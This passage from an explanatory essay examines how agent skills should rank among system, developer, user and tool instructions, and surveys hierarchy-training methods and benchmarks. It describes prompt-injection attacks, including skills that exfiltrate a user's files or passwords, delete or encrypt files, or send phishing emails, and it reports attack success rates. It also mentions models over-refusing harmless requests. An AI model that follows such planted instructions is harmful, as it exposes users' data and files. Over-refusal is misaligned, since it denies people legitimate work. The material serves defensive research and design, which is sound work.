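It is hard to decide when two skills are tied. If the harness treats skills as tied only when their descriptions are nearly identical, a publisher can avoid a tie by describing a slightly different job. If any overlap counts as a tie, an old company skill could block a better outside skill that does something the company never considered, and engineers would have to ask for the outside skill by name. That seems acceptable for releases, because the company wants its own procedure to run every time. For formatting a slide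 or tidying a spreadsheet, most people would rather have whichever skill does the job best.

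## Where should a skill rank among other instructions?

Once the harness has loaded the company's release-check skill, the skill's steps share the context window with the engineer's request, any standing instructions from the repository, and the web page's instruction to skip the scan. Developers train models to settle conflicts between these using an instruction hierarchy, which ranks message sources by authority.

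The idea dates from 2024, when Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above text from tools and other third parties. That year OpenAI also published the first version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary, summarises that version's order as platform, developer, user, tool. By default, the model had to treat instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool output as information rather than commands.

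### OpenAI's chain of command

The version of 27 October in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has six levels.

| Level | Main source of instructions | Example |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Model Spec | A ban on contributing to catastrophic risks |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or system messages | A rule for younger users |
| Developer | Whoever builds the application | A harness's standing instructions |
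| User | The person using the application | "Publish version 2.4" |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as defaults that context can override | Avoid swearing |
| No authority | Tool output, the model's own messages, quoted text | A web page's instruction to skip the scan |

The model first collects every instruction that might apply and gives each one the level of the message it came in. It then drops any instruction that conflicts with the wording or intent of a higher-level one, any that a later message at the same level supersedes, and any it suspects is a mistake. The model should ignore instructions in text with no authority unless a higher-level instruction "delegates authority to it".

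Skills and repository instruction files have no level of their own in this list, so they take the level of whichever message the harness puts them in. The role of that message may be weak evidence of who wrote them. OpenAI, for example, defines the user role as both input from end users and a catch-all for other data the model needs.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on 18 August 2026. The changes named in its *Model Release Notes* concern teenagers, false premises, outdated guidance for older models and a new section on the model's capabilities and limits. None of these changes affects the chain of command, but OpenAI also mentions a few small changes that it doesn't list.

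### Anthropic's principals

*Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, bases trust on who gives an instruction. The parties whose instructions Claude should act on are called principals. They are Anthropic, operators (who build products on its models and usually write the system prompt), and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but Anthropic adds that "this is not a strict hierarchy". Users have some entitlements that operators can't override, and an operator who asks for clearly harmful things loses some of Claude's trust.

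Claude should treat an operator like a fairly trusted employer and a user like a fairly trusted adult member of the public. If an operator gives an odd instruction without explaining it, Claude should usually follow it as long as a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. The more harm the instruction could do, the more context Claude should need before following it. Whether someone counts as an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, so a developer who builds an app and then uses it can be both. Operators can stop users from changing Claude's behaviour, or let them change it up to the limits of the operator's own permissions.

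Tool results, documents and search results don't come from a principal, even when a principal shares them, so Claude should treat any instructions they contain as information. For example, if a user forwards an email that contains instructions, Claude should note them but act on what its principals want. It can still trust a well-established programming tool more than an unreliable website.

Anthropic's examples of such content do not include skills, which are hard to classify. A SKILL.md file is a document, often written by someone who is not a principal. But an engineer who types /release-check plainly wants Claude to follow that document rather than summarize it.

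### Where harnesses put skills

Both companies' rules depend on how a skill reaches the model, and the harness decides that. In *When Context Gets Root*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this in six coding harnesses. They sorted text into three levels, from lowest to highest: tool output, user messages, and everything placed above ordinary user messages, such as system prompts and developer instructions. They identified a text's level from captured model requests, session histories, source code and tests rather than file names.

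They place skill metadata at the highest level and the body of an invoked skill at the user level. The level of repository instruction files varies by product. A harness loads these files automatically to give the model a project's standing instructions.

| Harness | Repository instruction file | Level |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md | User |
| Codex | AGENTS.md | User |
| Gemini CLI | GEMINI.md | User |
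| Qwen Code | QWEN.md | Above the user |
| Kimi | AGENTS.md | Above the user |
| OpenCode | AGENTS.md | Above the user |

The difference could determine whether release-check's scan runs. Suppose the repository's AGENTS.md file includes a line saying that releases need no scan. In Codex, AGENTS.md and the body of release-check have equal rank, and under OpenAI's rule the later instruction supersedes the earlier one. The skill's body arrives later, so the scan should run. In OpenCode, AGENTS.md outranks the body, so a model that went strictly by level would skip the scan. He et al. caution that their levels describe placement, and that not every model provider publishes a strict rule for conflicts.

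They also place skills at the same level in all six harnesses, which may hide differences among them. In their method, a text's level depends on how it enters the context window, so a skill body that the model reads with an ordinary file tool would start at the lowest level. Li and colleagues instead say that skill instructions have the same standing as the system prompt. Together, these accounts place the skill body at all three levels.

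Because of where metadata is placed, release-check-pro's description, which a stranger wrote, ranks above the engineer's own request, while the skill body that the engineer chose to invoke ranks lower. The company could use this by moving "never publish without a scan" from the body of release-check into its description, but any other publisher could do the same with its own rules.

### Two conflicts to test a ranking

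There are at least four positions on how a skill should rank. It could have an operator's authority, the authority of whoever installed it, a tier of its own between the user and tool output, or only as much authority as someone delegates to it for a task. All four rank release-check above the web page's instruction to skip the scan. They differ on how to resolve conflicts between a skill and the user.

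In one such conflict, an engineer in a hurry asks the agent to publish version 2.4 without the scan that release-check requires. The company wrote the skill for exactly this situation and wants it to override the engineer. In the other, the engineer has installed release-check-pro, a skill written by a stranger, and asks the agent to use it but skip its step of updating the changelog. Here the agent should follow the engineer, because the stranger has no authority over how the engineer keeps their files.

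| Position | Engineer asks to skip the company's scan | Engineer asks to leave the changelog alone |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Operator's authority | The scan runs | Release-check-pro edits the changelog |
| Installer's authority | The scan runs | The engineer and the skill tie |
| Own tier below the user | The agent skips the scan | The changelog stays as it is |
| Delegated authority | It depends on who delegated | The changelog stays as it is |

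### The operator's authority

Li and colleagues read the Agent Skills specification as putting an installed and activated skill at operator level, which they regard as a weakness. They argue that the skill's metadata is already in the system prompt, the harness treats its body as an extension of that prompt, and nothing marks either as untrusted. They accept that the outcome of a conflict between instructions depends on the model and the harness.

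Where He and colleagues found skills placed in the context window supports the operator-level reading for the metadata but not for the body. In Li and colleagues' own description, the model also fetches the body with a shell command, which would normally make the body tool output. The operator-level reading therefore depends on how the harness and model treat the body once it is loaded, since its position in the context window doesn't settle its rank.

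Operator rank suits the company's release-check as a rule for the future, because an employer's procedure should bind its employees' agents and Anthropic compares operators to employers. But giving every skill this rank would be dangerous. Like an employee, Claude is supposed to follow an operator's unexplained instructions if a business might have a reason for them. It would give a stranger's skill the same benefit of the doubt, so an unusual step in release-check-pro would look like company policy.

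### The installer's authority

If a skill's authority came from whoever installed it, a skill the company deploys through its managed settings would rank with the company's other instructions, and one the engineer downloads would rank with the engineer's. This would extend rules Anthropic wrote for people. Anthropic already bases trust on a person's role in the conversation, and it doesn't let operators grant users more trust than the operators have themselves. By the same logic, an engineer couldn't install a skill that outranks the engineer.

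This settles the scan dispute correctly but leaves the changelog undecided, because the engineer's request and the engineer's skill have the same rank. OpenAI's rule for equal ranks would wrongly favour the skill, because the rule prefers the later message and the skill's body loads after the request. The harness or the model would need an extra rule that a person's direct words override a skill they installed.

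Another problem is that installing a skill doesn't mean agreeing to everything in it. Li and colleagues call the difference between what a user approves and what a skill can do the consent gap. For example, release-check-pro uses its description and optional metadata fields to declare that it runs tests, sets a version number, edits the changelog and publishes to npm. The engineer approves those actions, plus whatever they happen to read in SKILL.md, but the skill gains access to everything the agent can do, including reading the engineer's private keys and sending files to any address the machine can reach. Every installed skill can take such undeclared actions because the specification doesn't require a skill to declare everything it does, or the harness to enforce what it declares.

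According to Li and colleagues, this gap is wider because the approval lasts for all future sessions, covers both minor and irreversible actions, and carries over to later versions of the skill. An engineer might reasonably have meant to lend release-check-pro their authority for one release, but they have lent it indefinitely.

It can also be hard to say who installed a skill. The release-check skill comes with a cloned repository, without anyone installing it separately. The engineer who copied the project may have accepted a prompt to trust the folder, but may not know the skill exists. If the agent installed a skill after reading a web page, giving the skill the user's authority would in effect give that authority to the page. To work, this position would have to count only deliberate installations and rank all other skills lower.

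### A tier between the user and tool output

A skill could instead have a fixed tier of its own, above web pages and command results but below any user. OpenAI's guideline level shows how this might work. Guidelines rank below the user, and context alone can override them, as when a request to talk like a pirate overrides the default against swearing. OpenAI reserves that level for its own defaults, but a personal checklist is much like one of those defaults. If the engineer has a skill that writes release notes in British spelling and asks for American spelling today, the agent should use American spelling without discussing it.

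Model developers would have to add a tier for skills and train models to respect it. He et al. sort the message types in four common model interfaces, two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic and Google, into just three levels, and none of the types they list is for skills.

The larger problem with this tier is that an engineer can cancel the company's mandatory scan by asking. Some companies may accept that for experienced staff. A company that doesn't would have to put the requirement somewhere else, such as in the harness's standing instructions, and use the skill only to explain how to run the scan.

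### Delegated authority

A different approach would be to treat skills as OpenAI treats tool output, which has no authority until a higher-level instruction delegates some. Under this rule, release-check-pro would have no authority of its own, but the engineer's request to use it for version 2.4 would authorize it to publish that version. The engineer excluded the changelog, so the skill could not change it.

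In an example from OpenAI, a user asks the model to follow the IT department's new security procedures on a company wiki page. An attacker has altered the page, adding instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. OpenAI wants the model to point out these steps and ask the user before making any changes, because the user delegated authority to the page only to improve security. These steps are relatively easy to spot, since few IT departments would ask for them. If the attacker had instead changed the address for sending backups, the change would be much harder to catch.

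Models need some form of delegation to ignore instructions in documents and still use skills. Phan (2026) argues in *The Skill Ceiling* that training a model to refuse embedded instructions will also break skills, unless something outside the text distinguishes a skill from an injected instruction. Phan, an independent author who developed the paper with several AI models, proposes signed lists of a skill's files, platform signals about where a text came from, and trust policies that organisations can configure. With signals like these, a harness could mark for the model which text the user requested, such as the skill, and which text nobody did, such as the web page's advice.

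The hard part is deciding how far the delegation extends. The skill's description is an unreliable guide because the skill's author writes it, and a publisher who wants broad authority can write a broad description. Li and colleagues point out that nothing checks whether the skill's body stays within its description. The optional field for allowed tools doesn't settle the matter either, because the specification doesn't say what a harness must do with it. Claude Code uses the field when it authorises tool calls, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, doesn't read it. A list of pre-approved tools also doesn't limit the skill, since it lets some calls skip a permission prompt without forbidding the others.

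The person who delegates could set the limits instead. For longer tasks, OpenAI already recommends a written record of what the model may do, with fields for the allowed tools, the maximum cost and the latest time. A record for release-check-pro might allow the test runner and one publication to npm, then expire. The expiry matters because a skill's text usually stays in the context window after its task is over, so the model might still apply the skill's steps when the engineer has moved on to something else. But few people will fill in a form before using a checklist, so the harness or the employer would have to supply defaults.

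Whether the engineer can skip the scan depends on who gave release-check its authority. If that authority comes only from the engineer's request, the engineer can skip the scan, just as they skipped the changelog. If the company's standing instructions tell the agent to follow release-check for every release, the authority comes from the company and the engineer can't withdraw it.

### Why one rank can't fit every skill

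In both conflicts, the engineer asks for one thing and a skill requires another, but only the company's skill should override the engineer. Ranking all skills above the user would therefore give the wrong result for the stranger's changelog skill, and ranking them all below the user would give the wrong result for the company's scan skill.

Equal rank doesn't help, because if the later instruction wins, the result depends on when the engineer speaks and not on which skill is company policy. If the engineer rules out the scan or the changelog edit in the original request, the skill's body arrives later and overrides the request in both cases. If the engineer objects after the skill has loaded, the objection overrides the skill in both cases.

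A skill's rank has to depend on facts that its SKILL.md file can't establish, mainly who supplied the skill and for what purpose. "Skill" describes a file format, which is a poor basis for authority. Companies send both binding rules and routine announcements by email, so it wouldn't make sense for employees to rank all email above or below their manager's instructions.

The installer's authority and delegated authority each use one of these facts, and they work better together. The supplier's rank would cap a skill's authority, and the delegation would limit that authority to certain tasks. Release-check would have the company's authority over releases and none over how the engineer writes emails. Release-check-pro would have at most the engineer's authority, only for the release they requested, and the engineer's own instructions would override it. A skill that arrived with a repository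 would have no authority until someone chose to use it.

Harnesses already have some of the information this needs. Claude Code, for example, distinguishes enterprise skills from personal and project ones when their names clash. It could use the same distinction to decide where in the context window to put a skill. The company would still have to decide who can waive the scan in an emergency. If nobody can, a faulty scanner could delay an urgent security fix.

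### Instructions that contradict nothing

A ranking only helps when two instructions conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the model as giving priority to higher-authority instructions "when conflicts arise". Suppose release-check-pro has a step that sends the build log to an outside address for diagnostics, and neither the engineer nor the company has said anything about build logs. No higher instruction forbids the step, so a model that only compared ranks would carry it out whether the skill ranked above the user or just above tool output.

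An instruction with the lowest rank still takes effect when nothing contradicts it, whereas one with no authority needs a positive reason to be followed. This gives delegation an advantage over a fixed tier, because the model would have to consider whether publishing version 2.4 includes sending the log to that address, and it might decide that it doesn't.

OpenAI also asks its models to consider whether an instruction conflicts with what a person evidently wants, even if they never said so. If an instruction seems unrelated to the user's aims, or its origin is unclear, the model should ask before doing anything that could cause harm. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a summary of a productivity article and pastes in the text, which ends with a request to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward the results to a stranger. The request is in the user's own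 message, and nothing else in the conversation forbids the search. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary and ask whether the user meant to include the email request.

Phan suggests a related test of whether following an instruction serves the user's interests. It would probably catch the forwarded emails and might catch the build log. It works less well for mandatory rules, because a scan that delays a release may serve the company more than the engineer.

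These checks all rely on the model noticing that something is wrong. In Schmotz and colleagues' demonstration, the backup step appeared to serve the user, fitted the task and contradicted nothing. The script behind it had no rank, because the model didn't have to read it.

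## How reliably do models follow an instruction ranking?

Ranking release-check above a web page protects the scan only if the model follows the ranking. A language model's basic design doesn't give a system message priority over a search result, so developers have to train the model to prioritize it.

Markers around each message show the model where the message came from. Developers train the model on conversations in which instructions from two labelled sources conflict, and they reinforce the response that follows the higher-ranked source. For example, OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to follow system messages over developer messages and developer messages over user messages, according to *Position, Role or Label?* (2026).

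### A training example

The conflicts don't have to involve anything harmful. In an example from *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), the system message asks the model to put the user's message inside XML tags (labels in angle brackets). The user's message asks the model to swap upper and lower case in the system message. Each message treats the other as the text to work on, so the model has to pick one. The two candidate responses would look roughly like this:

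| Response | Text |
| :- | :- |
| Preferred | `<text>Swap the case of every cased character for the system message.</text>` |
| Rejected | `eNCODE THE USER MESSAGE INSIDE TEXT xml TAGS.` |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on such pairs. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before this stage of training, and adjusts the model until it favours the preferred response more strongly than the copy does. Developers hope that thousands of varied pairs will teach the model the general rule about sources rather than a rule about XML tags, which would be useless. There is some evidence that this happens, as two models trained on these artificial conflicts followed the hierarchy better on four benchmarks of more realistic tasks, which included kinds of conflict absent from the training.

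Reinforcement learning is the other common method. The model writes its own responses, and a grader rewards those that follow the higher-ranked instruction. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used this method at OpenAI to train GPT-5-Mini, generating new adversarial examples as training went on. The model's average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

Guo and colleagues warn that a model can learn to refuse too much. A model that refuses everything never obeys the wrong instruction, so it would score well on a test that counts only those failures. An agent that learned to over-refuse might protect release-check's scan by refusing to publish anything. Studies of hierarchy training therefore also need to count refusals of harmless requests.

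### Training on five levels

Most hierarchy training has used three or four levels and treated every violation as equally serious. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) uses five levels, numbered from the top, and treats some violations as more serious than others.

| Level | Source of the text |
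| :- | :- |
| 0 | The platform's own rules |
| 1 | The developer's system prompt |
| 2 | Settings for an individual user |
| 3 | The user's message |
| 4 | Data and tool output |

The ranking has five levels, from 0 (highest) to 4 (lowest), and each level must prevail over every level below it. That makes ten pairs of levels, and the researchers built training and test examples for all of them.

Their training objective adds one term to ordinary DPO. Training adjusts the model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

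$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta r - \delta(i,j)\big)\big]$$

$$\Delta r = \log q(y_w) - \log q(y_l), \qquad q(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
| :- | :- |
| $\mathcal{L}$ | The loss |
| $\mathbb{E}$ | The average over all training examples |
| $x$ | The prompt, which contains a conflict between two levels |
| $y_w$, $y_l$ | The preferred response and the rejected response |
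| $i$, $j$ | The higher level, which $y_w$ obeys, and the lower level, which $y_l$ obeys |
| $\pi_\theta$ | The probability that the model in training gives to a response |
| $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | The probability that the frozen copy gives to the same response |
| $q(y)$ | How many times likelier the model in training is to give response $y$ than the frozen copy is |
| $\Delta r$ | How much more strongly the model favours $y_w$ over $y_l$ than the copy does |
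| $\beta$ | A scaling constant, set to 0.1 |
| $\delta(i,j)$ | The added term, a margin that depends on the two levels |
| $\sigma$ | The logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1 |
| $\log$ | The natural logarithm |

In ordinary DPO, $\delta$ is zero for every example. A positive $\delta$ keeps the loss high until the model favours the right response by a wider margin. Bolliger and Jäger tried two formulas for $\delta$. The linear version, $\delta = \alpha(j-i)$, depends only on how far apart the levels are. The bilateral version, $\delta = \alpha(j-i)(k-1-i)$, also grows with the rank of the level under attack. The number of levels, $k$, is five, and $\alpha$ is set to 0.3.

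Under the bilateral version, the margin is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8 for a tool output that contradicts a platform rule and 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3 for one that contradicts the user. Dividing by $\beta$ gives the target for $\Delta r$, which is 48 in the first case and 3 in the second. The training therefore pushes much harder against violations of the platform's rules than against contradictions of the user.

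The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 8,700 preference examples. They added markers for each instruction level and a learned signal indicating which level each token belongs to.

| Training | Conflicts resolved correctly | Same conflicts in plain text, without markers | Harmless requests refused |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| None | 24.5% | 66.0% | 4.4% |
| Ordinary DPO | 81.4% | 79.0% | 12.0% |
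| Linear margin | 71.9% | 84.3% | 2.4% |
| Bilateral margin | 83.8% | 79.3% | 5.7% |

The bilateral margin beat ordinary DPO by only 2.4 percentage points on conflicts, and the researchers trained each version once, so that gain could be chance. The fall in refusals, from 12.0% to 5.7%, is more convincing. The jump from 24.5% overstates what training achieved, because the untrained model had never seen the markers and gave an empty response to about half the conflict prompts. In plain text, the untrained model already resolved 66.0% of conflicts, so the bilateral version's gain in that format was about 13 points.

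How far apart two conflicting instructions were in the ranking mattered more than the choice of margin. The bilateral version resolved 97.5% of conflicts between platform rules and tool output, but only 71.9% of conflicts between neighbouring levels. Disputes about a company's skill often involve neighbouring levels, such as an employer's procedure and an employee's request.

In another run, the researchers merged the top three levels into one for training. With the linear margin, this raised the overall score from 71.9% to 77.8%, but the model resolved only 51.1% of conflicts between the developer's prompt and the user's settings, because its training had treated the two as one level. The study didn't test agents that act through tools or attackers who tailor their text to this training.

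### More ranks than the training had

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a small, fixed set of trust levels is wrong for agents. Current models learn fewer than five levels, each tied to a message type, and trust all text of one type equally. But a coding agent may receive guidelines from system prompts, skills and tool descriptions that deserve different amounts of trust. A group chat can have administrators, moderators and ordinary members, all of whom write "user" messages. A research agent may learn how reliable a source is only when it reads it, after training has ended.

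Their alternative is to state each instruction's rank in the prompt. The harness wraps every instruction in a numbered tag, and the prompt starts with a rule that privilege 1 overrides privilege 2, and so on. If two instructions have the same number, the later one wins. In a second format, the numbers are arbitrary scores and the higher score wins, which lets a harness insert a new rank between two existing ones. With the first format, a company could give release-check's scan a 1, the engineer's request a 2 and release-check-pro a 3.

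Zhang and colleagues built 853 tasks to test whether models can follow such tags. In 427, the model solves a short Python problem while following 12 style instructions with up to 12 ranks. One instruction might ask for two-space indentation, another for four spaces and another for tabs, and the code must follow whichever has the highest rank. The other 426 tasks come from 46 real agent applications and have up to seven ranks. None of the conflicts is presented as an attack, and the ranks are random, so a model can't guess from the content which instruction ranks highest.

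The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 33.2% and the small Qwen3.5-4B 4.1%. A model fails a task if it breaks even one winning instruction, so these pass rates understate how often models follow individual instructions. The coding tasks have six winning instructions on average, and a model that independently followed each one 90% of the time would pass only 53% of tasks with six. The researchers estimate that errors in the benchmark also limit the attainable score to around 80%, which is still far above 42.7%.

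They also made three versions of the coding tasks with the same number of winning instructions.

| Ranks | Conflicting pairs |
| -: | :- |
| 6 | None |
| 8 | 4 |
| 12 | Up to 11 |

Nearly all of the six models tested did worse at each step up in difficulty. From the easiest version to the hardest, accuracy fell by 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 24.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the number of conflicts increased along with the number of ranks, the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the drop. In practice the two will usually grow together, because each new skill brings its own instructions.

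GPT-5.4 scored 15.5% on the coding tasks with no reasoning and 60.9% at the highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each lost about eight points when the researchers expressed the same order of priority as scores instead of ranks. Small changes to the priority scores that kept the order intact also changed the pass or fail result on at least 8% of tasks for five of six models, though ordinary variation between runs could account for part of that.

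A company that adopts such tags should therefore use few ranks. It also needs a harness that stops other people from writing tags, since the benchmark assumes a trusted party assigns them all.

### Where models go wrong

A wrong answer doesn't reveal whether the model missed an instruction or saw it and chose badly. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, looked for the cause in the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. They divide failures by the stage at which the reasoning first goes wrong. In the release-check case, the stages would be these:

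| Stage | How the agent could lose the scan |
| :- | :- |
| Identifying instructions | Its reasoning omits the skill's scan step |
| Resolving the conflict | It notes both instructions and sides with the web page |
| Carrying out the decision | It decides to run the scan, then publishes without it |

One study tested Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on conflicts between a system message and a later user message, with zero, four or eight ordinary exchanges in between. Failures generally increased with distance. With no exchanges in between, Qwen mostly failed by resolving the conflict wrongly, but in longer conversations it increasingly missed the system message's instruction. This matters for skills because a skill's body can sit in the context window for hours before the agent reaches the step where its instructions apply.

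In one failure at the last stage, the system message contained a secret access code and told the model never to include it in a response. The user asked for the system's instructions as pseudocode. The model noted the ban in its reasoning, then wrote pseudocode that included the access code. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on safety conflicts were of this kind. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer, so these diagnoses are estimates.

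Models can often recognize that two instructions conflict but still fail to follow the higher-ranked one. In a test with Gemma, the system message required English and the user later asked for French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time after one intervening exchange and never after eight. When asked directly whether the request conflicted with a higher instruction, it answered correctly almost every time.

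Kariyappa and Suh designed two checks for instruction conflicts that need no extra training. The input check runs while the model writes its main response, and uses the same model to judge whether the latest message conflicts with anything above it. If it does, the harness discards the response, adds a warning and starts again. The output check reviews the finished draft, and the model rewrites it if it breaks a higher instruction. This check can also catch cases where the model made the correct decision but failed to carry it out. It added 48% to the median response time, compared with 17% for the input check.

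The output check cut failures on formatting and wording rules by 81% to 99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The gains were smaller when an automated attacker could revise its message up to eight times. Against this attacker, the input check reduced successful attacks by 56% for Gemma, 45% for GPT-5.3 and less for Claude.

The input check flagged almost all the attacks that succeeded, but the model followed them despite being warned about the conflict. A harness that stopped the task when the check flagged an attack, instead of passing the warning to the model, could have blocked most of them. It would also interrupt some legitimate tasks, and attackers would start writing text to fool the check.

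### What current models score

Models did poorly in early tests of instruction hierarchies. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that on IHEval, a 2025 benchmark, performance dropped sharply when instructions conflicted, and stating the hierarchy in the prompt did little to help. According to Bolliger and Jäger, *Control Illusion* (2025) showed that lower-ranked text could override higher-ranked instructions by claiming expertise or some other authority.

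Later models do much better, though unevenly. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions. Some scenarios set the system's rules against a user's request, and others hid an instruction in a tool's output. The table shows the share of cases in which the model followed the higher-ranked instruction.

| Model | System against user | User against tool output |
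| :- | -: | -: |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Grok's scores show that a developer can't infer one kind of resistance from the other. Resistance also depends on the type of injected instruction. On average, models resisted 86.8% of attempts to make them disclose another customer's support ticket, but only 63.9% of attempts to suppress a tool call that the user's task required. The web page that tells the agent to skip the scan is an attempt of the second kind. Models may be worse at detecting an attack that leaves out a step than one that sends data to a stranger.

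Warnings in the system prompt now help some models. A detailed warning about instructions in tool output raised the average score on conflicts involving such instructions from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok improved from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Qwen stayed at about 5%. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) found a smaller effect. Telling models to put higher-level instructions first raised the share of responses that visibly did so from 1.3% to 9.1%. But the judge was given only the response, so it could easily miss cases where a model followed the right instruction without saying so.

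Developers report still higher scores for their newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 99.99% on tests in which users try to override system or developer instructions. It scored 99.79% on tests with malicious instructions in outside content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them.

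These internal tests use attacks from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, which OpenAI also trained Astra against. Astra may therefore score better on them than it would against an unfamiliar attacker. The scores also don't give the odds of a real breach. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about the earlier model's figures of the same kind, which measure success across OpenAI's test environments.

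### Attackers who keep trying

An attacker can try again with different wording, which an average score per attack doesn't account for. Gray Swan, a security firm, measures the chance that at least one of several attempts gets a model to take a harmful action, such as stealing data or making an unauthorised payment. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra, even with its safeguards on, and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

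Anthropic's models show the same effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for the two later models.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
| :- | -: | :- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
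| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

Opus 5's reported figure is better than Astra's, but the two may come from different versions of the test. The passage that Schneier on Security quotes lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0% within 15 attempts, while OpenAI reports 27.0%. These results don't cover Opus 5.5, which Anthropic has since released.

If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance, an attacker would succeed within 100 attempts about 99% of the time. The measured rate of 63% suggests that nearly every attack failed in some scenarios, while others were easy to attack. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th without safeguards,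 or 57.1% with them. Opus 5 has since withstood all attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A good result in one setting doesn't guarantee a good result in another, so a company needs results for the tools its agents use.

Average accuracy is the right measure for accidental conflicts, such as when a repository's old instruction file contradicts release-check or the engineer wants a different changelog format. A leading model given two or three clearly separated ranks will usually follow the right instruction, and someone can correct an occasional mistake. Accuracy is likely to be lower with a cheaper model, a long session or a ranking with many close levels.

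An attacker has better odds than an average suggests, because they can test a hostile web page's wording on the same commercial model before publishing it. The page may then reach thousands of agents. If Astra resists 99.79% of attacks, its average in OpenAI's test, about two in a thousand similar attacks would succeed. If one of them makes an agent publish a package containing a password, the company can't reliably take it back. A trained ranking makes that less likely, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard ensuring that the scan runs.

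## How often do agents obey harmful skill files?

Most tests of instruction ranking hide their attacks in web pages and other tool output, which developers teach models to distrust. Models have less reason to distrust a skill, because people install skills for the agent to follow. Schmotz and colleagues argued in October 2025 that a filter for instructions in data can't help. In their demonstration, a fake backup script uploaded the user's presentation. Claude Code had asked for permission to run Python commands while it edited a slide, and the researchers chose the option that stops further questions. That approval usually covered the upload too, because the backup script also ran in Python. The attack worked equally well whether it was in the skill's description or its body.

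In Claude's web interface, the upload failed because the interface allowed outgoing traffic only to package managers. The researchers then changed the skill so that Claude's reply included a link whose address contained a password from the last slide. Opening the link would have sent the password to the attacker. Claude itself didn't block either version. A demonstration with one altered skill can't show how often such attacks succeed. The same three researchers and Luca Beurer-Kellner later worked on a benchmark that measures this.

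### The SKILL-INJECT benchmark

*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) planted harmful instructions in 23 skills for jobs such as editing documents, handling payments and training models, then gave agents ordinary tasks that called for those skills. The agents ran in Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, with each run in an isolated container. A separate language model then read the agent's output, files and shell history, and judged whether the agent had finished the user's task and whether it had carried out the planted instruction.

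Some of the instructions were ones an agent should never follow, such as deleting the user's files, encrypting them and sending the key elsewhere, or emailing phishing links to every contact. The researchers call these obvious injections. The actions are clearly harmful, but a skill can disguise them, for example by presenting a deletion as a routine file check. The table gives the attack success rate in a single run and the share of injections that worked at least once in five runs.

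| Model | One run | Five runs, different positions in the file | Five runs, position, skill and task all varied |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
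| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% | 19.4% |

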